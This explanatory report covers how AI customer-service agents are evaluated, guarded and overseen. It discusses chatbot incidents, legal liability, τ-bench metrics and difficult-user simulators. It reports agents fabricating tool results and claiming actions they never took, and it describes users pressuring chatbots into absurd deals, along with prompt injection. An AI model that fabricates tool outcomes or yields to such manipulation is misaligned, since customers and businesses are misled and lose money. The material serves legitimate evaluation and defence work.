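# Evaluation, guardrails and oversight for AI agents facing uncooperative users

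## What goes wrong between a demonstration and real customers

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that carries out tasks over several steps by calling software tools, such as a booking or refund system. Businesses use agents to answer customers' questions, process refunds and recommend products. The organisation that deploys an agent normally gives it a policy, a set of written rules on what it may do for a user. Developers tend to demonstrate agents with users who know what they want, say it clearly and tell the truth. Real customers lose their order numbers, change their minds and wander off the subject, and a few lie. Researchers and companies call users uncooperative when they do not help the agent do its task properly. The practical problem is to find out how often agents fail with such users and to limit the damage from those failures.

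### Two early failures

Discussions usually still start with two incidents from 2022 and 2023, although both are old for this technology and involved chatbots that mainly produced text.

In 2023 visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, noticed that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars there and, out of curiosity, asked the chatbot for some computer code, which it supplied. Screenshots spread, other people joined in, and one user got the chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, the chatbot's reply called the deal a legally binding offer. Business Insider's reporter wrote that it was not legally binding, and no court ever ruled on the question.

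Retellings usually leave out the chatbot's refusals. Aharon Horwitz, head of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, said that users had tried for hours and mostly failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. The reporter concluded that it had essentially passed the test. That seems generous, because a chatbot that gives in to even a small share of such users has a fault.

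The customer in the other case did nothing wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because another page on its site, which the chatbot's answer linked to, ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

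The tribunal did not find that an AI had made up the refund rule, although later accounts, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, say that one did. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place some weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the error may have come from a badly written script. PYMNTS also reports a clearer case of invention from April 2025, when the support bot of Cursor, a maker of programming software, told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and a co-founder had to correct the error in public.

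An agent can fail users who pressure it as well as those who simply believe it, and these failures need different tests. A firm that tests only for pranksters will not catch a wrong refund rule, and one that checks only the accuracy of answers to sincere questions will not learn how the agent behaves after an hour of pressure.

### Who answers for what the agent promises

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason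 why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

Someone like the buyer of the one-dollar Tahoe would struggle to show reasonable reliance, because a person who has worked to extract an absurd price can hardly claim to have trusted it. But this is an inference from the legal test. Nobody in the case before the tribunal had acted in bad faith, and the tribunal did not consider whether a chatbot's promise can form a contract. Its decision also carries limited weight as a precedent because it settled a small claim and, as the American Bar Association publication Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision.

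A German appeal court reached a similar result in May 2026 and came closer to addressing users who act in bad faith. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm heard a claim by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW against Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments. When asked, the company's chatbot had falsely said that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the system worked autonomously and that the material behind it contained no such claim. The court rejected this defence, partly because the company had stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction to the model and a filter on the word for "specialist". The court reasoned that if this was easy afterwards, the company could have done it before launch. Because the questions in this case were neutral, the court expressly left open whether the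 same holds for false answers that a user provokes with loaded questions. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026); the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case involving an actual promise. A chatbot had given a user a wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and then offered to pay ¥100,000 if the address was wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the user's claim and that the judgment is final. According to Sixth Tone, one of the court's reasons was that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf. That reasoning applies only partly to shops and airlines, because a retailer's agent makes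 statements about the retailer's own terms in the retailer's own sales channel, while the developer of this general-purpose chatbot was not selling university places.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on trade law, contains the most explicit rule about bad faith, but it has no force until a state enacts it. Under the model law, whoever uses an automated system is responsible for its output, even when the output is unexpected. An optional article makes an exception: the other party may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The exception would not have helped Air Canada, because Moffatt had no reason to suspect anything. The Tahoe's buyer plainly knew, but both conditions must hold. The first may become harder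 for companies to meet, because a dealer who installs a chatbot today has probably read about Watsonville and could reasonably expect something similar.

Anastasia Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, would rather extend the existing doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business must honour what it led a reasonable customer to believe its representative could do. The business chooses and configures the chatbot and can monitor it, while the customer cannot tell which promises are authorised. This argument is strong for people like Moffatt but weaker for the customer in Hinojosa's opening example, taken from a social media post of February 2026. That customer reportedly spent an hour pressing a small British firm's chatbot until it produced a code for 80 per cent off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The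 hour of haggling is some evidence that the customer doubted the chatbot's authority, and Hinojosa concedes that the customer's conduct makes this case easier to resolve.

Lawmakers and regulators have concentrated on stopping companies from blaming their AI systems. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision comparable to the Canadian and German ones. In Britain, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. The guidance is not binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but breaking the underlying law can cost a firm up to 10 per cent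 of its worldwide turnover. Companies in these countries would be wise to assume that they will pay for mistakes their agents make with honest customers, but it is still largely untested whether they can escape a promise that a dishonest customer extracted.

### From message to changed record

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that the headphones she bought do not work and she wants her money back. An ordinary program runs the chat and sends a language model the shop's policy, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model can produce only text, either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a single request to outside software in a fixed format that the program can run.

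The model first generates a question asking the customer which order she means. When she gives the order number, it generates a tool call to look the order up. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation, showing that the order was for £80 headphones delivered twelve days ago. The shop's policy allows refunds on faulty goods within 30 days, so the model generates a second tool call, requesting an £80 refund from the payment system. The program runs this one too. The money leaves the shop's account, the order's status changes from "paid" to "refunded", and the model writes to the customer that her refund is on its way.

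OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, such as updating a record or sending a message. A mistaken lookup wastes a few seconds, but it can also expose private details if it opens another customer's order. A mistaken refund costs money, and some actions are hard to undo. For example, an airline may resell a cancelled seat within minutes.

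The agent's closing message also doesn't prove that anything happened. Engineers at Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, stress that an agent's words and actions are separate outputs. The model can write that a refund has gone through when it never generated the call to issue it, or it can refund the wrong order and describe the result flawlessly. Finding out what happened requires checking the order record.

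This is why a wrong answer does more harm when an agent can act on it than when a chatbot can only state it. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer, but human staff handled his claim and refused it. The chatbot that offered a Tahoe for one dollar likewise had no way to complete the sale. If Air Canada had used an agent with a refund tool and the same wrong rule, it would have paid Moffatt, and every other bereaved traveller who asked, until somebody noticed.

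### What a demonstration controls

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, publishes a tutorial with a refund agent for a music store. The sample customer gives his full name, says he made the purchase last week and politely asks for help. This suits a tutorial, which has to show the mechanism, but a sales demonstration built the same way holds constant several things that the shop will not control when real customers use the agent.

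In a demonstration, the presenter writes the script, so the request is one the agent can handle and includes the details it needs. The presenter also plays the customer or chooses who does, so the customer doesn't falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. After launch, the shop can no longer count on suitable requests or honest customers. In *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, a talk about customer support at the ride-hailing company Lyft, Nick Ung and Akshay Sharma (2026) warn that an agent with careful instructions and useful tools can still be unready for a real conversation.

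A demonstration also involves fewer attempts than real use. A language model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions, and a demonstration usually shows one run. If an agent handles a certain request correctly nine times in ten, and the attempts are independent, one demonstration will probably go well, but the chance that eight customers in a row all get the right result is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 per cent. A user who wants something forbidden needs only one success. If a trick works once in a hundred tries, someone who tries it a hundred times has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63 per cent. The chance may be higher in a case like Watsonville, where people could learn from one another's screenshots.

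Finally, someone is watching a demonstration and can stop it, while nobody reads most customer conversations as they happen. Fullpath's first warning was an automatic alert about unusual traffic on the dealer's site. The second came a few moments later from an employee who had seen a post about the prank.

### Difficult and adversarial users

Uncooperative users fall into two groups. The first is difficult users, who have an honest goal but are vague, impatient, contradictory or off-topic. The headphone customer would be difficult if she wrote "it's broken, sort it out", named the wrong product, complained about the courier and demanded an answer before she had found her order number. She is entitled to her refund, and the agent fails if it gives up on her or refunds the wrong item. Researchers now reproduce some of this behaviour by having a second language model play the customer, as in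 the benchmark τ-bench.

An adversarial user tries to get something the policy forbids by deceiving or pressuring the agent. For example, a customer whose headphones work and arrived 45 days ago insists that they came last week and that a member of staff has already promised him a refund. The agent fails if it gives him the refund. Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run shop, attracted customers like this.

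It can be impossible to tell an honest customer from a dishonest one by a single message. A customer whose parcel was lost and one who has it at home can both write "It never arrived." An agent that treats every such message as a lie will mistreat honest customers, while one that believes them all will pay out on false claims. Judging character better helps only partly. It is more reliable to check the claim against something the user cannot alter, such as the delivery record.

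A related danger comes from third parties who, unlike uncooperative users, do not talk to the agent themselves. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes prompt injection, in which untrusted text or data entering an AI system contains instructions meant to override its existing ones. An outsider might hide such instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads while working for an honest customer, who may then be the victim.

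### Where the safeguards act

The shop first evaluates the agent by testing it before customers use it, and repeats the tests after each change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an evaluation into tasks, trials and graders. Each task has defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and each task needs several trials because outputs vary. Graders score the results. For the refund agent, one task might be to handle a request from the man whose 30 days have run out. The grader should check that his order still has the status "paid" at the end, however courteous the conversation was.

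A guardrail prevents a forbidden action while the agent is working. It can be an instruction to the model ("never refund after 30 days"), a second model that checks the conversation or the proposed action, or ordinary code. A persistent user may talk a model out of following an instruction, but nothing he writes affects a line of code in the payment system that compares the delivery date with today's date. In Hinojosa's example, the British firm's order system rejected the 80 per cent code that its chatbot had produced, so the owner only had to cancel the order. But code can check only what is on record, and no database shows whether a pair of headphones really crackles. OpenAI advises combining fixed rules with models that do the checking, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

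When the agent cannot or should not continue, the system needs a fallback. It may refuse, stop, undo an action or make a handover, in which a person takes over the conversation or the decision. If the headphone customer cannot find her order number after three tries, the sensible fallback is a handover to a member of staff who can search by address and already has the conversation on screen. Fullpath used a blunter fallback and switched off the chatbot on that dealer's site.

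Monitoring means recording and checking what the deployed agent does, so that somebody finds its failures and acts on them. The shop would keep the tool calls as well as the chat, and a person should hear the same day about a sudden rise in refunds on one product. The CMA, which uses refunds as an example, says someone with suitable experience should regularly review exchanges with consumers, especially to check whether the agent got the time limits and amounts right. If it didn't, the CMA says the firm should correct the agent's instructions quickly.

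That review is already part of human oversight, the arrangements by which people approve, review, correct or stop an agent's actions. The timing matters. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting that lets the agent propose a sensitive tool call, such as cancelling an order, but pauses the run until a person approves or rejects it. The shop could require this for every refund above £200 and let the £80 ones through. Review after the event takes less of the customer's time but catches fewer errors. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes a man who contacted BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 X3. The dealership's chatbot offered him C$27,162.79, which was the amount he still owed on the car, and booked an appointment to complete the deal. An employee spotted the error only after the offer had gone out, and phoned to withdraw it. The dealership reinstated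 the offer after the broadcaster CBC got in touch.

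## τ-bench: testing agents on simulated customers

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a collection of customer-service tasks for testing AI agents. In every task one language model works as the agent while a second, the user simulator, plays the customer. Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn, Pedram Razavi and Karthik Narasimhan introduced the benchmark in June 2024, and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, maintains it. The announcement of the latest version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, calls it the de facto standard. That is a vendor's view of its own benchmark, but researchers at Amazon, Anthropic and Princeton have all spent time using or correcting it.

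### One task from start to finish

The first release had 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. *Τ-bench*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, describes a kind of shop task in which the customer wants to return one item and exchange another. Suppose a customer has received an order with a $50 kettle and a $180 office chair. She wants to return the kettle and exchange the chair for the cheapest version of the same product, which costs $140.

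The user simulator follows a hidden instruction that gives the customer's identity, her request and what she will accept if she cannot have everything. In this case she will take whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts first. The instruction can also set her manner. Other researchers have built tests around vague, impatient and off-topic customers. The agent never sees the instruction. It receives the shop's policy, a list of 15 tools and the customer's messages. It can look things up in an invented database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the tools change that database.

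The customer first asks for both the return and the exchange. The agent looks up her order and the prices of the chairs. The policy normally lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to tell her to choose between getting $50 back for the kettle and $40 back for switching to the cheaper chair. She picks the kettle. The agent asks her to confirm, then makes a tool call with the order number, the kettle's item number and the payment method for the refund. If the agent had exchanged the chair right away, it would have used up her one change on the smaller refund.

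The simulation's tools can block some mistakes, such as using a payment method that does not belong to the customer. The designers deliberately left other rules for the agent to apply. For example, the airline's booking tool may accept a number of bags without checking the charge, which depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin class.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Here the order must show a return of the kettle, and nothing else may have changed. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. It can phrase its replies in any way and make any number of lookups within a limit of 30 actions.

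This grading misses some errors. An agent that returned the kettle before the customer confirmed would still pass. So would one that disclosed somebody else's order, because reading a record leaves the database unchanged. The method also needs a single correct outcome, so the hidden instructions specify the customer's second choices precisely, though a real customer might be happy with several outcomes.

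Still, there is good reason to concentrate on changes to records. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined where agents first went wrong. Each additional mistake in a step that changed a record cut the odds of success by up to 92 per cent on the airline tasks and up to 96 per cent on the retail ones. A 92 per cent cut in the odds would lower a 90 per cent chance of success to about 42 per cent.

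### Succeeding every time

Two agents that each complete 75 per cent of their test runs can be very different to work with. Suppose the first has a 75 per cent chance of success on every task, while the second always completes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. The shop can find out which requests the second agent fails and send those to staff. It can't limit the first agent's failures this way, because that agent could fail on any request.

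τ-bench separates such agents with a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent completes a task with probability p each time, it completes it k times running with probability p<sup>k</sup>. For eight attempts the first agent scores 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 10 per cent. The second scores 75 per cent, since its probability is 1 on three quarters of the tasks and 0 on the others. Every other agent with the same average falls somewhere between these extremes.

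Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate, (c/n)<sup>k</sup>, comes out too high on average. A better one considers every possible group of k runs among the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each group consists entirely of successes with probability p<sup>k</sup>, so the expected number of all-success groups is C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup>. The number that actually occurs is C(c, k), because every run in such a group must come from the c successful ones. Dividing the second number by C(n, k) therefore gives an estimate that is right on average:

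pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent completes a task in six of eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent, and that of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21 per cent. The estimate of pass^8 is zero, because the only group of eight runs includes the two failures. An estimate from a single task is crude and becomes useful only when averaged over many tasks.

Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one task it equals 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, estimated by 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). This measure suits someone who can generate eight versions of a program and keep the one that works, but not a shop, which cannot try a customer's refund eight times and keep only the correct attempt.

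An adversarial user needs only one success, so the right measure of their prospects is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. A trick that works once in a hundred tries on average has a pass@100 of about 63 per cent. The user's pass@k equals one minus the agent's pass^k at refusing, which is the chance that the agent refuses all k times. The customers in the original τ-bench aren't trying to cheat, so measuring resistance to customers who lie has required adversarial versions of the airline tasks.

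The first results, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. With GPT-4 simulating the user, GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, completed 61.2 per cent of the retail tasks and 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was just under 25 per cent. If every retail task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have completed a fair number of tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

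The benchmark's creators also read one GPT-4o run for each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty runs failed, four of them because of faulty instructions to the simulated customer. In 12 of the other 36, the agent chose the right kind of action but entered a wrong detail, such as another item's number. It made a wrong decision in nine, gave wrong or incomplete information in eight and finished only part of the request in seven. When the researchers removed the policy, GPT-4o's airline score fell by more than 20 percentage points, while its retail score changed much less, apparently because a model can guess much of how a shop works but has to read and apply an airline's rules on baggage and cancellation.

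### Customers who use tools themselves

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company to the benchmark and gave the simulated customer tools of her own. If her simulated phone loses its signal, for example, she can read the status bar, switch off airplane mode or turn on mobile data, but the agent has to work out what is wrong and tell her what to do. The agent controls the company's side and can, for instance, enable roaming on her account. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works. The researchers combined faults from 15 groups to generate 2,285 tasks and chose 114 for the standard test. Running one of these tasks with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer cost about 15 cents.

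GPT-4.1 completed 74 per cent of the retail tasks, 56 per cent of the airline tasks and 34 per cent of the telecom tasks. To find out why telecom was so hard, Barres and colleagues removed the customer, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone directly. GPT-4.1 then scored 18 percentage points higher, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding someone else through the repair, but scores also fell on longer repairs even when the agent controlled everything.

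The simulated customer makes mistakes too. Two annotators read each of 200 conversations and found at least one simulator error in 47 per cent of the airline conversations, 40 per cent of the retail ones and 16 per cent of the telecom ones. Most of the errors were harmless. Errors that made success impossible, such as contradicting the customer's own goal, occurred in 13 per cent of airline conversations, 12 per cent of retail ones and 6 per cent of telecom ones, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can make up.

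These errors limit the score of even a flawless agent. If fatal simulator errors occur at random in 13 per cent of airline runs, such an agent would average 87 per cent, and its pass^4 would be only about 57 per cent. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability may thus come from the simulator. The error rates are for GPT-4.1 as the simulator, and another model might do better or worse. Even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may not behave like a real customer. Other researchers have tested this by replacing the simulator with 451 people.

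### Wrong answers in the answer key

An agent can also fail because the benchmark's answer is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits Amazon researchers, in *SABER*, with finding errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The Princeton leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the main kinds: answer keys with the wrong passenger details, tasks that asked for impossible actions because the dates had passed, and tasks that expected the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent could pass those cancellation tasks only by breaking the policy, which is a serious fault in a test of whether agents follow rules.

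An agent that completed all 26 sound tasks and none of the 24 faulty ones would have scored 52 per cent. The best score on Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, was 56 per cent, but newer figures suggest that the leading agents of 2025 failed fewer of their customers than this implies. The highest accuracy on all 50 tasks is 58.8 per cent, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, but 83.1 per cent on the 26 sound ones. This implies that the best agents matched the answer key on roughly a third of the faulty tasks. Old airline scores are therefore a poor guide to how good an agent was, and are unreliable for ranking agents with similar scores.

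Scores can also be too high. In December 2025 the Princeton team withdrew the results of one agent design because its instructions included worked examples taken from the test. The tasks and their answers are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not.

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, with corrections to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. The corrections drew on Amazon's audit and on contributions from others, including Anthropic. According to systems-analysis.ru, airline success rates rose by about 14 to 20 points when Sierra reran several models. Retail scores changed less, ranging from a slight fall to a gain of 5.5 points. The effect differed from model to model, so adding a fixed amount to an old score can't convert it to a new one. A τ-bench result means little unless the tester states the version of the tasks and the model that played the customer.

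### Phone calls and a bank's paperwork

By the spring of 2026, leading models regularly completed more than 80 per cent of the older text tasks. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, marks τ² as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. τ³ added two harder settings.

In the first, the customer calls by phone. The simulated caller may have an accent, sit in a noisy café and interrupt when the agent takes too long. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it cannot identify the caller and so fails the rest of the task. At launch, voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of the tasks with clean sound and 26 to 38 per cent under realistic conditions. The best text agents completed about 85 per cent. Sierra reports that the best voice score rose from 30 per cent for a model from August 2025 to 67 per cent for one from April 2026.

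The second new setting is a bank with 97 tasks. In earlier settings, agents received the whole policy at the start, but here they must search 698 documents for the rules that apply, and some of their tools appear only in those documents. On average, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3 per cent. Giving agents the right documents raised the best success rate to only about 40 per cent, so finding the rules was just part of the problem.

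In May 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first on Sierra's *τ-knowledge* with 37.4 per cent and a pass^4 of 20.6 per cent. A gain of 12 points in about two months suggests that these figures, too, soon went out of date. The accompanying analysis of thousands of runs is likely to stay relevant for longer. Weaker agents searched once at the beginning and relied on what they found, while the strongest searched again when the conversation changed, for instance when a customer mentioned a medical emergency. Many agents also did everything the customer asked but failed because they took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. The comparison of databases catches these extra actions, which a test that checked only for the requested action would miss.

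### From accuracy to reliability

A pass-or-fail score treats all failures alike. In airline runs that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project analysed, one agent refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. Another had a customer with a budget of $1,000 and charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. Both get zero, as does an agent that politely gives up and changes nothing. (The runs come from the agent design with the leaked examples, which should if anything have helped it.)

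Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrowed a broader idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They divide it into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with altered conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and what the consequences are.

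The central measure of consistency starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half and then equals 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same as (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>. With p estimated from repeated runs, this leads to:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

The agent with a 75 per cent chance on every task scores 0.25, and the one that always completes the same three quarters of them scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the researchers wanted a measure that does not simply repeat the success rate. Outcome consistency can also be calculated from pass^k, since the average of p(1 − p) is the difference between pass^1 and pass^2. It equals one minus four times that difference.

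The Princeton team ran each task only five times, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true consistency of 0.25 would score 0.40 on average, because five runs can easily have the same outcome by chance. An earlier preprint of the paper stated the calculation incorrectly, so consistency figures quoted from it may differ.

To measure robustness, the researchers made a fifth of operations fail, changed the format of the data or reworded the instructions, and then divided the agent's new success rate by its old one. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The score is one minus the average of (c − y)<sup>2</sup>, where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For safety, they multiplied the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of the violations,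 and subtracted the result from one. A language model judged the violations and will have made some mistakes. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because good behaviour in 99 runs would hide a disaster in the hundredth.

They tested 15 models, released over the 24 months up to mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general research and office tasks. They conclude that reliability has risen much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Progress differed across the dimensions of reliability. Newer models are better on average at estimating their chances of success, and they break fewer rules. The remaining violations are mostly wrong charges and refunds. Many models still do worse when someone rewords the instructions. Outcome consistency has improved little,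 and small models are often at least as consistent as large ones.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy needs some care in customer service, because one measure of reliability, predictability, depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always declares itself certain of success gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Across the 13 agents listed in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the correlation between accuracy and predictability is 0.96. Much of the progress in the overall reliability score on these tasks may therefore reflect progress in accuracy. Outcome consistency supports the Princeton conclusion more strongly, since its correlation with accuracy is only 0.25. One agent completed 78.5 per cent of its runs with a consistency of 0.50, while another completed 32.1 per cent with a consistency of 0.69. These numbers are rough because there are only 26 tasks, and the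 two most accurate agents are just three runs out of 130 apart.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real work, with higher minimums where no person checks its actions. These minimums would need to be strict, because the top-ranked agent on the sound airline tasks has a safety score of 0.99 but still broke a rule in about 2 per cent of its runs. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 similar conversations a day could expect around 200 violations.

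## Simulated customers who are vague, impatient or off-topic

The simulated customers in τ-bench mostly answer the agent's questions and stay on the subject, so a high score doesn't measure how well an agent would handle someone who types "Book train, 2" and then starts talking about holidays. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a deliberately difficult user simulator to test this. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

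### Four ways of being difficult

Researchers at Seoul National University based the simulated customers' behaviours on marketing studies of awkward customers and logs of real chats with language models. They left out fraud, so the simulated customers are difficult but not adversarial.

Some simulated customers ask for services the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool has no option for choosing seats. Others talk about their interests or ask for the agent's opinion, and complain if it ignores these digressions. Impatient customers start politely, but they may turn to insults, threats or demands to hurry when the agent admits a failure or has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each new provocation makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical to the end. The remaining customers send incomplete messages,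 either a few words or a sentence cut off partway ("I want to res").

Simulating such customers could easily worsen a problem τ²-bench already had, where the simulated customer's own errors make success impossible. For example, if a customer digresses so much that she never gives her travel date, no agent could book the right train.

Shim and colleagues therefore split each customer's goal into a list of pieces of information, such as the destination and the number of passengers. A language model ticks off each piece as the customer mentions it. When the simulator cuts a message short, the lost part stays on the list and the customer has to give it later. If the customer tries to leave with pieces still on the list, the program adds them to the message. Another check keeps the customer from leaving before the agent has had a chance to act. After the conversation, a model checks again for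 missing pieces, and the researchers rerun any conversation that fails. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, only 37 failed, and about half of those were false alarms.

An agent that fails this test has almost certainly received all the information it needed. The information may have come late or in fragments, but the agent is expected to handle that.

### How much the behaviours cost

The researchers used 157 tasks from the original τ-bench and 89 from MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about booking restaurants, accommodation, taxis and trains. Five models attempted every task four times with a cooperative customer and four times with each kind of difficult one, for a total of 24,600 conversations. As in τ-bench, the researchers graded conversations by comparing databases and limited each one to 30 steps, where a step is one tool call or one message to the customer.

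Averaged across the models and both sets of tasks, digression lowered the success rate the most, by 29.1 per cent relative to the rate with cooperative customers. Incomplete messages lowered it by 18 per cent, requests for unavailable services by 12 per cent and impatience by 11 per cent.

These drops are relative, so small losses by weak models count heavily. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 12.0 to 6.8 per cent on τ-bench when customers digressed, a relative drop of 43 per cent but a loss of only about five percentage points. The average loss from digression was about 11 percentage points. The strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell from 92.7 to 89.3 per cent on MultiWOZ and from 45.5 to 39.5 per cent on τ-bench. Qwen3-235b, a much larger open model, lost 20 points on MultiWOZ.

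GPT-4.1-mini's MultiWOZ score fell to 78.1 per cent with customers who both wrote incomplete messages and asked for unavailable services, though neither behaviour alone had lowered it below 88 per cent. That combination is quite natural, since someone typing in a hurry may well not know what the chatbot can do.

### What the agents did wrong

When customers asked for unavailable services, several models kept looking for a tool that did not exist. On MultiWOZ, an agent has to look up a tool's instructions before using it. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever looked up the same instructions twice with cooperative customers, but did so about once every two conversations when customers asked for unavailable services. GPT-4.1-nano wasted so many steps this way that the share of its runs that failed by hitting the step limit rose from 15 to 26 per cent. The models should have said that the service was unavailable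 and continued with the rest of the request.

Qwen3-235b rarely repeated its lookups, but it made up the results of tool calls it had never made. These fabrications rose from 0.33 to 1.13 per conversation. This may be worse for a customer than a stalled agent, because she could leave falsely believing she has a booking.

Customers who went off topic distracted agents from the task. With these customers, Qwen3-235b failed to make any booking in a required category 189 times, compared with 59 times with cooperative customers. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints for ignoring small talk, and the complaints used up more steps. It ran out of steps and failed in 44 per cent of its MultiWOZ runs.

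Impatient customers made every model apologise more. The share of apologies among Qwen3-30b's messages on MultiWOZ rose from 3 to 25 per cent. Shim and colleagues suggest that the apologies use up steps and delay the task, which makes the customer angrier still. Their own results give this explanation little support, because Qwen3-30b completed 41.0 per cent of the MultiWOZ tasks with impatient customers both before and after they raised the limit to 50 steps. The extra steps did help with digressing customers, where its success rate rose from 27.2 to 34.6 per cent, still well below the 47.8 per cent it reached with cooperative ones. Failures may also lead to the apologies, because the simulated customer becomes angry after a failure and the model then has a reason to apologise.

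When customers sent incomplete messages, agents called tools with fields that don't exist, such as one for seat type. GPT-4.1-mini did this about once per conversation on MultiWOZ, twice as often as with cooperative customers. This almost never happened on τ-bench, where the agent has the full instructions for every tool from the start. Developers could probably avoid many of these errors by supplying the instructions up front, even if the model got no better at understanding terse customers.

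### The missing exit

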